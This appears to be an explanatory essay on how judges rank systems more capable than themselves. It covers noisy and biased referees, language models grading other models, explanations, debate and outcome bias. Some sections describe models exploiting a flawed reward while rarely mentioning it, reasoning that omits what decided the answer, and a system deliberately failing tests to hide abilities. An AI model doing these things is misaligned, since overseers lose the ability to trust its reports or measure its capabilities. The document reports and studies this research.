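With a referee who is right 70% of the time, a player who is right 90% of the time agrees with the referee in 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% of cases, and a player who is right 80% of the time agrees in 0.56 + 0.06 = 62%. The better player still comes first, but by four percentage points instead of ten. In general, the gap in agreement equals the gap in skill multiplied by (2r − 1), where r is the referee's accuracy. Here that factor is 0.4.

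The smaller gap takes much more data to detect. The table gives the number of decisions needed from each player for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. These numbers are for two players who face separate sets of decisions.

| Referee is right | Agreement with the 90% player | Agreement with the 80% player | Decisions needed per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% | about 200 |
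| 90% | 82% | 74% | about 420 |
| 70% | 66% | 62% | about 2,250 |
| 60% | 58% | 56% | about 9,600 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

A referee who is right 70% of the time can thus rank programs as reliably as a perfect one, but needs about eleven times as many decisions. That was feasible for Crafty, which could process thousands of old moves. A hospital comparing two programs for a rare cancer may never have 2,250 cases for each. A referee who is right less than half the time on two-option questions would reverse the ranking, although anyone who knew this could reverse it back.

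A judge who knows the referee's accuracy can also calculate the players' true accuracy. If a player agrees with a 70% accurate referee 66% of the time, the player's implied accuracy is (0.66 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40 = 90%. Without the referee's accuracy, the judge can only rank the players. The champions' scores likewise only support a ranking. The two versions of Rybka gave the champions quite different scores from Crafty's, and Guid and Bratko explicitly reject the reading that Kasparov's score of 0.130 means he gave away a pawn every eight moves.

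Guid's second model, which does not need a single best move, treats the referee as a measuring instrument with some random scatter and a bias, a consistent error in one direction. A bathroom scale that adds three kilos to everyone still shows who is heavier. The ranking goes wrong when the bias differs between people, or when the scatter is large compared with the real differences.

To check whether bias differed between players, Guid compared Crafty's scores at shallower depths with its scores at 12 plies, using 100 random sets of 500 positions per player. The scores shifted by about the same amount for all the champions. Because the standard was Crafty's own score at 12 plies, this check could not have detected a bias that Crafty had at every depth. The repeats with Shredder and Rybka are better evidence about such a bias, but all four programs choose moves by searching ahead and scoring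 the resulting positions, and they may share some biases.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The two-option calculation holds only if the referee's errors are independent of the players'. Suppose the referee is wrong on 30 decisions out of 100 and the weaker player on 20. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 6 decisions and both right on about 56, which gives the 62% in the table.

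Now suppose the referee and the weaker player learned from the same flawed textbook, and they err together on 9 decisions instead of 6. They are both right on 100 − 30 − 20 + 9 = 59, so they agree on 68. The better player's errors are still unrelated to the referee's, so those two still agree on 66. Three extra shared errors have put the weaker player first. If the referee had also made all 20 of the weaker player's errors, their agreement would be 90%.

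With independent errors, a larger sample brings the ranking closer to the truth, but with shared errors it makes the judge more confident in the wrong ranking. A more accurate judge has fewer errors to share, which is one reason to prefer a strong judge even where a weak one would be enough in theory.

This problem matters in practice because developers now use language models to grade other language models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether these judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. They gave 39 models more than 8,000 hard questions from 14 fields, once as multiple choice and once with free answers. Nine models then marked the free answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's actual accuracy and how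 far its mistakes overlapped with each judge's.

Counting shared answers would not have been enough to measure that overlap, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel and colleagues built on an older measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

error overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

It is 0 when errors coincide only as often as expected from the two accuracies, and 1 when agreement is complete. Their own version also uses the probabilities the models give to each option and distinguishes between different wrong answers. In the textbook example, the referee and the weaker player have an overlap of (0.68 − 0.62) ÷ 0.38, or about 0.16, which was enough to reverse a ten-point difference in accuracy.

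All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, because a capable model will resemble a capable judge when both get answers right. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were lower but still clear, between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. The effect of similarity was larger for the smaller judges.

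In one comparison, the judge reversed the ranking of two models, as in the textbook example. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a much smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias also appeared between models from different families, so choosing a judge from another company does not necessarily avoid it.

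The study found a correlation between similarity and higher marks but did not establish that similarity causes them. Establishing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, which nobody yet knows how to do. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the study found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different developers, which is worrying for anyone hoping that better models will make better judges.

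A judge can check for this problem by marking some decisions against known answers. If those marks rank the players differently than the referee does, shared errors are a likely reason. In the two-option example, about 200 decisions per player with known answers would probably reveal the right order, whereas the biased referee's marks would not, however many were collected.

### Certifying a classifier without an answer key

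Known answers often come from people, who make mistakes. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to compare people with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, when nobody knows the true categories. They calculate the highest average accuracy the people could have and the lowest accuracy the classifier could have. If the classifier's lowest is above the people's highest, the classifier is more accurate than the average person who labelled the items.

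The limit on human accuracy comes from the annotators' disagreements. Two annotators who were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right on 81% of items, so they would agree at least that often. If two equally accurate annotators agree on only 64%, neither can be right more than 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For a larger group:

highest average human accuracy = √(average agreement between pairs of annotators).

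When annotators agree on a wrong answer, the limit rises, which makes them look more accurate than they are and raises the score the classifier must beat. The argument assumes that an annotator is at least as likely to be right on items another annotator got right as on items overall, which is plausible where some items are easier than others. The formula is only approximate when annotators differ in skill, and Xu and colleagues give a stricter version with a higher limit.

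The estimate of the classifier's accuracy is the share of items on which it agrees with the annotators' combined label, such as the majority vote. This share is a safe minimum for its true accuracy if we also assume that, when the combined label is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the mistake.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people had labelled each pair by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators' average accuracy could be at most 87.9%, or 90.4% by the stricter formula. A language model called SemBERT matched the majority label on 91.9% of the pairs. Given the method's assumptions, Xu and colleagues were more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT beat the average annotator. On a test of whether sentences are positive or negative in tone, another model matched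 the combined label on 97.1%, against an upper limit of 93.9% for the human annotators. With only 1,821 sentences in that test, they were at most 62% confident that the model beat the average annotator.

The second assumption is the weak point, because many classifiers also learn from people's labels. Suppose three annotators label 100 sentences as positive or negative. All three are right on 70 of them. The other 30 are sarcastic, and only one annotator notices the sarcasm in each, with each annotator noticing it in ten. Every annotator is therefore right on 80 sentences, while the majority is right on 70. Any two annotators agree on 80 sentences, so the method puts average human accuracy at √0.80 ≈ 89% at most, or 93% by the stricter formula. A classifier that has learned to copy the majority perfectly is also right on only 70 sentences, but it matches the majority on all 100, so the method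 certifies it as better than the average annotator.

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions using pictures of coloured shapes in which the most common colour or shape was known. Ten people labelled 100 pictures, and both assumptions held. But the classifiers had learned from computer-generated pictures whose contents were on record, so they had no human labelling mistakes to learn. The test is therefore weak evidence about classifiers trained on human labels. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers wherever possible to check the assumptions. Their certificate also concerns the average annotator, so a certified classifier may still be worse than the best annotator or a specialist.

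### A minimum but no maximum

A judge sometimes needs to establish that a system cannot do something, such as help anyone build a weapon. Evaluators have long accepted that tests are poor at this, usually because the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out the ability. In the October preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that the judge's own perception also limits what tests can establish.

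Mahran describes any judge or system by the inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that look the same to it form a group, and all the groups together form its partition. For example, if a judge can tell gulls from ducks but cannot tell species of gull or species of duck apart, its partition of gull and duck pictures has two groups.

The preprint then defines an "echo test", in which the judge sends a picture and the system must return one that the judge cannot distinguish from it. A system that cannot tell gulls from ducks has to respond to both in the same way, so its response can match at most one of them. A judge who tries both pictures will always catch it. If a system passes on both, it must be able to tell them apart, and the judge has established a minimum for what it can distinguish.

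A system that recognises twenty species of gull can also pass by returning the same standard gull picture for all of them. Its replies are then identical to those of a system that has only the categories "gull" and "duck", so the judge cannot tell which it is facing, however many questions it asks. A judge who knew the gull species could test for finer distinctions and might establish a higher minimum for the system's ability, but would face the same uncertainty about distinctions finer than those.

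Even where the judge can see a distinction, a system that fails a test of it may still be able to draw it. A system that can tell gulls from ducks may return a gull for both on purpose. Failure shows that the ability is missing only if the system passes whenever it can, which Mahran calls cooperation. A safety argument that uses only a model's behaviour to show that it lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model was cooperating.

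These results are proofs about an idealised system whose replies depend only on what it can tell apart in the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. Any randomness in its answers counts as part of the input. The judge must be able to perceive the replies, and each of the judge's groups must contain a reply that the system could give. To establish the full minimum, the judge must also test every input within the scope of the claim, which is possible with four pictures but not with every prompt a language model might receive. A judge who tests one gull and one duck learns only that the system separates those two pictures.

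The proof that a system can hide finer distinctions shows only that suitable replies exist. To produce them, the system would still need information about how the judge groups inputs and a way to work out the replies. Whether current models can do this, and whether they do, are empirical questions that the proof doesn't answer.

The minimum concerns what the system can distinguish, not how competent it is. A photocopier would pass the echo test perfectly, since it returns exactly what it receives, but it cannot name a bird. Competence does require some ability to distinguish inputs, since a system that cannot tell two inputs apart will get at least one of them wrong whenever they have no correct answer in common.

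Crafty's ranking also relied on the champions' cooperation, which was reasonable to assume because they were playing for the world title and had good reason to choose the best moves they could find. If one of them had deliberately played like a club player, both Crafty and Rybka 3 would have scored him as one.

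## Whether the machine's explanation helps the judge

A judge who cannot work out why a machine reached a decision can ask for an explanation, and many programs give one without being asked. An image program may highlight the parts of a picture that counted most toward its result, and a language model may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers. People generally like having these explanations, but they do not necessarily judge better with them.

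### What an explanation has to achieve

A useful explanation raises the judge's acceptance of right decisions more than of wrong ones. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 50 right and 50 wrong. The judge decides correctly by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Good judgments out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 + 25 = 60 |
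| With explanation | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 + 20 = 60 |

The explanation leads the judge to accept five more right recommendations and five more wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions stays at 60. If it had raised acceptance of the right ones to 80% and lowered acceptance of the wrong ones to 40%, the judge would have made 70 correct decisions.

The total can mislead when the program is usually right. If 80 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong, a judge who accepts them all without reading them makes 80 good judgments. The same acceptance rates as before give 56 + 10 = 66 good judgments without the explanation and 64 + 8 = 72 with it. The judge makes six more good judgments with the explanation, but still accepts right recommendations only 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

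### What happened when researchers tried it

Much of the early evidence that explanations help came from experiments in which the program was more accurate than the people it advised. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed experiments in which explanations had seemed to improve people's decisions, and found that the program alone would nearly always have done better than the person and program together. In a nutrition task, for example, people alone were right 46% of the time, the program alone was right 75% of the time, and the two together were right 74% of the time.

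Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the program and the participants were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. Some saw only the program's recommendation and its stated confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument. People working with the program were more accurate than either alone, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. They often helped when the program was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

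A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how the harm happens. If the program highlights only the words that support its verdict, a reader may stop at the cheerful first sentence and miss the complaint at the end. Highlighting the evidence for both verdicts reduced this effect but did not make people more accurate overall.

Recent experiments mostly agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with a program that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed correct advice in 69.9% of cases without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They followed wrong advice in 60.0% of cases without an explanation and 62.3% with one. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Together, these rates mean that participants either followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in about 62% of cases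 without explanations and 65% with them. That is an improvement, but they would have reached 75% by always following the program.

The same experiment tested a different kind of openness by showing some participants the two assessments behind the program's advice, one based on photographs and the other on technical specifications. Mishra and colleagues had picked the cars so that the program was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not. Participants still followed the advice more often when they saw agreement, while seeing disagreement did not change what they did.

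A written explanation can be especially persuasive to people new to AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI who had started with the right answer switched to the program's wrong one in 73.3% of cases when they read a text explanation. This was the worst result among several groups and formats, so it overstates the usual effect. By contrast, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found in an experiment that participants welcomed explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not change how much of the advice they accepted.

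Explanations look more promising when they give readers something to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who trusted the program less used the underlying evidence more. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was modest, and it does not show that checking made anyone more accurate. Readers can also spot contradictions within an explanation without knowing the right answer, and Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such contradictions made people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

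### Written reasoning may leave out the real reason

An explanation may also be a poor account of how the machine reached its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls written reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer.

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and computes each piece from all the text before it, so the reasoning it has already written can influence its answer. But the question is part of that text too, and a cue in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Training typically rewards correct answers or answers people like, and a model can earn either reward without listing everything that influenced its answer.

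Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning led to its answer by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early experiments, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues put superficial cues in the prompt and found that models wrote plausible justifications for answers that the cues had caused. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and models could still arrive at the correct answer. If removing a step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on that step.

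In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the first method to models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. If the model chose C only when given the hint, the hint had very likely changed its answer. In those cases, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

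In a further experiment, researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Some wrote an elaborate argument for the wrong answer instead. Anyone who read only those arguments would have looked for a logical error and missed the reason for the choice.

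Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also appears without them. A model may give the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justify it differently each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

These models are old, and their rates do not carry over to current ones, but the problem remains. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can use the written reasoning to see what a model is doing. Reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor. OpenAI acknowledged lower monitorability in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

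How much faithfulness matters depends on what the judge wants from the text. If a model prints a proof and every step is sound, the theorem is true even if the model found the answer some other way. But a doctor reading a program's explanation for recommending hormones to a patient cannot confirm the recommendation from the explanation alone, and needs to know whether the listed factors decided it.

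### Reading the steps when the result is known

There is good reason to look at the steps as well as the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can answer a test question correctly because it saw the question in training. It would score the same as a model that worked the answer out, but it might fail on a new question. They propose assessing whether the written steps are valid as well as faithful. A skilled reader can check validity on the page, but checking faithfulness requires experiments like those with the hints.

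People find it hard to agree on how good the steps are. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had pairs of raters assess 106 attempts by an AI agent to complete web tasks. The raters judged whether each attempt had achieved the user's goal and, separately, whether the agent had gone about it well. An agent that did everything right but was blocked by a login page would fail on outcome and pass on process.

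The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the formula for error overlap between language models. Kappa was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process, or 0.36 when the researchers derived the process verdict from the raters' detailed scores. The raters disagreed on the outcome of 22 tasks and the process of 29. This difference is too small for this sample alone to firmly establish that process is harder to judge, but the result is plausible because it is usually easier to tell whether a table is booked than whether someone searched for it sensibly.

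A methodical process can also distract a judge from a bad result. One agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, and the rater was inclined to pass it. But the automatic verifier built by Rosset and colleagues found a cheaper car in the same search results than the one the agent chose. The rater concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step".

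After reading the verifier's reasons, raters changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcome, nearly all from success to failure. The reasons referred to screenshots that the raters could look at again, and in the Porsche case the cheaper car was visible. This kind of explanation can pass the test in the table above, because raters could easily have dismissed a false objection. Without such a check, the changed verdicts could mean only that the verifier had persuaded them.

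*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether scoring an agent's steps adds anything when the result is already known. The agents in the study wrote tests for faulty software. A good test fails while the fault is present and passes once someone repairs it. The agents could run their tests on the faulty code but never saw the repair. The researchers later ran each test on the repaired code, and on code with an unrelated change, to check whether it detected the right fault. Only 208 of 1,255 attempts produced a test that did.

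Five language-model judges read the agents' logs and scored the work without seeing these later results. Yan and colleagues then tried to predict which tests were good, first from the visible result and the cost of the attempt, and then with the judge's score added. They report the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen good test above a randomly chosen bad one, which would be 0.5 if the predictions were guesses. The chance was 0.826 with the visible result and cost alone.

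The four smaller judges, with 4 to 14 billion weights, added nothing distinguishable from zero. The largest, with 32 billion, added 0.050. Much of this extra information was also available from simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run its test. When the prediction included those counts, the large judge added only 0.020, and a stricter analysis could not rule out zero.

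The steps were more informative when the visible result did little to show whether a test was good. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, as they should, fewer than a third were good. Among those whose steps scored above the median, 42.0% were good, compared with 17.2% of the rest. The study covers one kind of programming task, and 91% of the good tests came from two software projects. It also does not show whether the results hold for a judge with far more than 32 billion weights.

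What the judge knows when it scores the steps also matters. Telling the large judge the visible result raised its ranking accuracy from 0.728 to 0.831, with the agents' logs unchanged. A score that seems to measure good reasoning then partly counts the result a second time, as with outcome bias in people.

### Choosing between advisers who disagree

Sometimes a judge hears from several advisers who know more than the judge does and contradict one another. A few chess amateurs modelled this situation with a game called Deception Chess, in which a weak player plays against a chess program with advice from three stronger players. One adviser is honest, and the other two secretly want the weak player to lose. The organiser managed only two games, so they are useful mainly as illustrations.

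The weak player won the first game but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had argued against a move the honest adviser wanted, and a chess program later confirmed that the deceiver's alternative was better. The deceivers had also given mostly good advice early in the game to gain trust. When the honest adviser later proposed giving up a pawn for what he thought was an easily won ending, everyone found it suspicious and the player declined.

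In the second game the player was a beginner, and the advisers were much stronger. They could discuss little beyond the next move or two, so they fell back on general principles, and the honest adviser had trouble showing why his principles were the right ones. With time running out, a deceiver urged the beginner to capture a rook. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder. The beginner took the rook, lost his queen and was soon checkmated. He had also misunderstood some of the notation, which would have hurt him even with three honest advisers.

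In larger experiments, participants have judged advisers by their advice alone. In *The Expert and the Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues asked 272 participants, mostly students at York and Southampton, eleven questions about economic policy. After each question, participants saw the answers of two computerised advisers. One, which the researchers call the Expert, usually gave the correct answer 85% of the time. The other, the Charlatan, always gave the answer most popular with laypeople in an earlier survey, which was correct for six of the eleven questions. Participants then chose one adviser to answer all the questions for them, and most earned money for each correct answer.

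Only 15% chose the Expert. In a second version, the researchers explained exactly how the Charlatan picked its answers, and about 28% chose the Expert. The difference could have been due to chance.

People tended to choose the adviser who agreed with them more often. This is sensible if the advisers' errors are unrelated to one's own, for the same reason that Crafty could rank players stronger than itself. Here the Charlatan shared the participants' errors by design. Suppose a participant is right on 47% of the questions, the average in the first version. Each question has four options, and a wrong Expert picks one of the three wrong answers at random. The Expert and the participant then agree on

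0.47 × 0.85 + (0.53 × 0.15) ÷ 3 = 0.426,

or about 43% of questions. The popular answers had attracted 63% of laypeople on average, so a typical participant should expect to agree with the Charlatan 63% of the time. Anyone who knew how the advisers worked should therefore have chosen the one with whom they agreed less, unless they expected to get nearly three quarters of the questions right themselves.

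Seeing the correct answers moved participants toward the Expert only slowly. After feedback on all eleven questions, 46% of participants in the first version and 52% in the second chose the Expert. The researchers could explain most choices by assuming that people counted each adviser's correct answers but gave extra weight to the adviser they had first picked.

Skill in the subject does not remove the difficulty. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports a test of 102 chess players at tournaments in Lebanon. The players chose one of four answers to say who stood better in a position and by how much, and they could revise their choice after seeing an adviser's. One adviser, an International Master, was right on 75% of the positions. The other, a casual player, was right on 15%, which is worse than guessing.

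Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they did not know which adviser they had. Knowing the adviser's strength helped. Among the weaker players who disagreed with the adviser, 39.2% adopted the master's answer when they knew his rating, compared with 14.0% who adopted the casual player's when they knew he was unrated. Many players still kept to their own view. Across both conditions, the master's advice raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, but the weaker half of the players could have gained 30.0 points and the stronger half 22.0 by following it whenever it was likely to help.

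### Debate and persuasion

The advisers could not argue with each other in either of these experiments. In a debate, two advisers defend opposite answers, each attacks the other's case, and a less informed judge decides. Supporters of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate. For judges that were themselves language models, the figure rose from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, which gave the judges some evidence they could rely on.

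These judges lacked a text, which is a milder handicap than lacking the skill to follow an argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, using language models as judges. The judges did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. When everyone had the same information and the debaters were more capable, as on mathematics questions, the results were mixed. The models in both studies are far behind today's, but the beginner in the second chess game was in the harder situation. A quotation would not have helped him see that his queen was in danger.

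Current systems are also very good at persuading people who hear only one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's minds more reliably than winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. They were also about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The experiments measured what people believed or gave afterwards, and an adviser can influence both with true or false claims.

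The systems' advantage came mostly from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching. A large amount of information makes a judge's work harder even if nearly all of it is accurate. Suppose an argument depends on one false claim, and the judge has time to check five claims chosen at random. The judge has a one in two chance of finding the false claim if the argument contains ten claims, but only a one in eight chance if it contains forty.

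## How many results it takes to tell skill from luck

A judge who knows how a machine's past decisions turned out can count the good results without following any argument. But results depend partly on luck, and showing that a machine is skilled usually takes far more of them than people expect. Psychologists have measured how much people read into a few results, or even one.

### What people make of a single result

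In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania short descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

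Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

People judging a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so a later experiment used simple bets. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the decision to take the certain $200 9.3 if the gamble would have won and 15.1 if it would have lost. The samples were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

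Baron and Hershey told their students everything the decision maker knew, so the outcome should have made no difference. They accept that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the decision maker may have known more than the judge. This is usually the case with an opaque machine, so a bad result should lower the judge's opinion of it, but often only a little. Suppose a good forecasting program fails in 30 cases out of 100 and a mediocre one in 35. If a judge thinks a program is equally likely to be either one and then sees it fail once, the chance that it is the good one should drop from 50% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%.

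### Giving up on a program that errs

People often react much more strongly than that. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the largest, 1,036 people estimated where American states rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. Some first watched the model make ten forecasts and saw the correct answers, some made ten forecasts themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $1 would depend on the model's forecast for one more state or on their own.

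The model missed the true rank by 4.3 places on average, while the participants missed it by 8.3, so participants in every group could expect to earn more by using the model. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the data, reports how many participants chose the model.

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own | 157 of 261 (60%) |
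| The model's | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

The people who had seen both sets of forecasts chose the model least often, although they had the best evidence that it was better. Across the five studies, 610 of these 741 people had watched the model outperform the human forecaster. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

High expectations partly explain this. The control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Participants in every group still thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. They seem to have judged the model's small errors more harshly than their own large ones.

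### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them a piece of advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far people moved toward it:

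weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and then guesses 153 has moved halfway to the advice, a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 for advice labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for the same advice labelled as other people's. In a further experiment with the airline task, 88% of participants preferred to bet on an algorithm over another participant, and 66% preferred to bet on it over themselves. Professionals were less receptive. When 70 people working in American national security made forecasts, they gave little weight to advice from any source. With advice from an algorithm, they were less accurate than members of the public.

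Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the drop in the airline study came after people had watched the model perform. This explains most of the conflict between the two papers. But *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports a test designed to bring out aversion in which people still preferred the algorithm's advice.

In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments suggesting that easily recognised errors put people off algorithms more than equally large errors that are harder to spot. In two of the experiments, participants avoided other people who made easily recognised errors in much the same way.

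Who normally does a job also affects how serious an error seems. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described an admissions test that missed 16 of 30 students who would later fail to graduate. When people normally did the job, participants rated the error's seriousness at 5.01 out of 6 if an algorithm made it and 4.23 if a human officer did. When algorithms normally did the job, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60.

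Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined results from 76,142 people and found that consumers had a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations), which depended strongly on context. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, covering more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment.

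One reason people give up on algorithms is that they often assume, wrongly, that an algorithm cannot learn from its mistakes (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022). Even if a particular program will repeat an error, anyone judging it still needs to know how often that kind of case comes up and how often the alternative fails. A handful of memorable errors is not enough to estimate either rate.

### Settling the terms before looking

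To guard against these reactions, a judge can decide before seeing any results what counts as a success, what to compare the machine with, and how many cases to collect.

The judge has to define success first, because a judge who tries many definitions will usually find one that makes the machine look good. Suppose a program has no real advantage, and someone tests it on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an advantage or disadvantage by luck alone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

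A success rate also means little without a comparison. In the invented prostate cancer example, a program that recommended hormones to everyone could have a 95% success rate, even though the cancer would not have spread in 90% of the men anyway.

The number of cases matters because chance produces streaks. If the judge checks after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks convincing, a program with no skill has many chances to pass by luck. With ten equally spaced checks, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of wrongly concluding that it has skill rises from 5% to about 19%. Statistical methods that allow early stopping compensate for the repeated checks by setting a stricter threshold for each one.

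### Telling 55% from 50%

Suppose a program predicts whether a share price will go up or down, and someone claims it is right 55% of the time. A coin would be right 50% of the time. We want a test with only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a coin is right more or less than 50% of the time (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting a program that is truly right 55% of the time (the power).

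The success rate in n independent trials varies around the true rate, with a standard deviation of

√(p × (1 − p)) ÷ √n,

where p is the true rate. For a coin this is 0.5 ÷ √n. A coin's result falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50% only 5% of the time, counting both directions, so the program must score above

0.50 + 1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √n.

A 55% program will clear that threshold 80% of the time if its true rate lies 0.84 of its own standard deviations above it. Its standard deviation is √(0.55 × 0.45) ÷ √n, or 0.497 ÷ √n. The gap of 0.05 must therefore cover both distances:

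0.05 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) ÷ √n.

This gives √n = 1.398 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 28, so n is about 780. The program passes if it is right at least 418 times. With 100 trials, the threshold would be nearly 60%, and a program that really was right 55% of the time would reach it only about one time in six. Failing a 100-trial test would therefore be very weak evidence that the program lacked skill.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials:

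| True success rate | Trials needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

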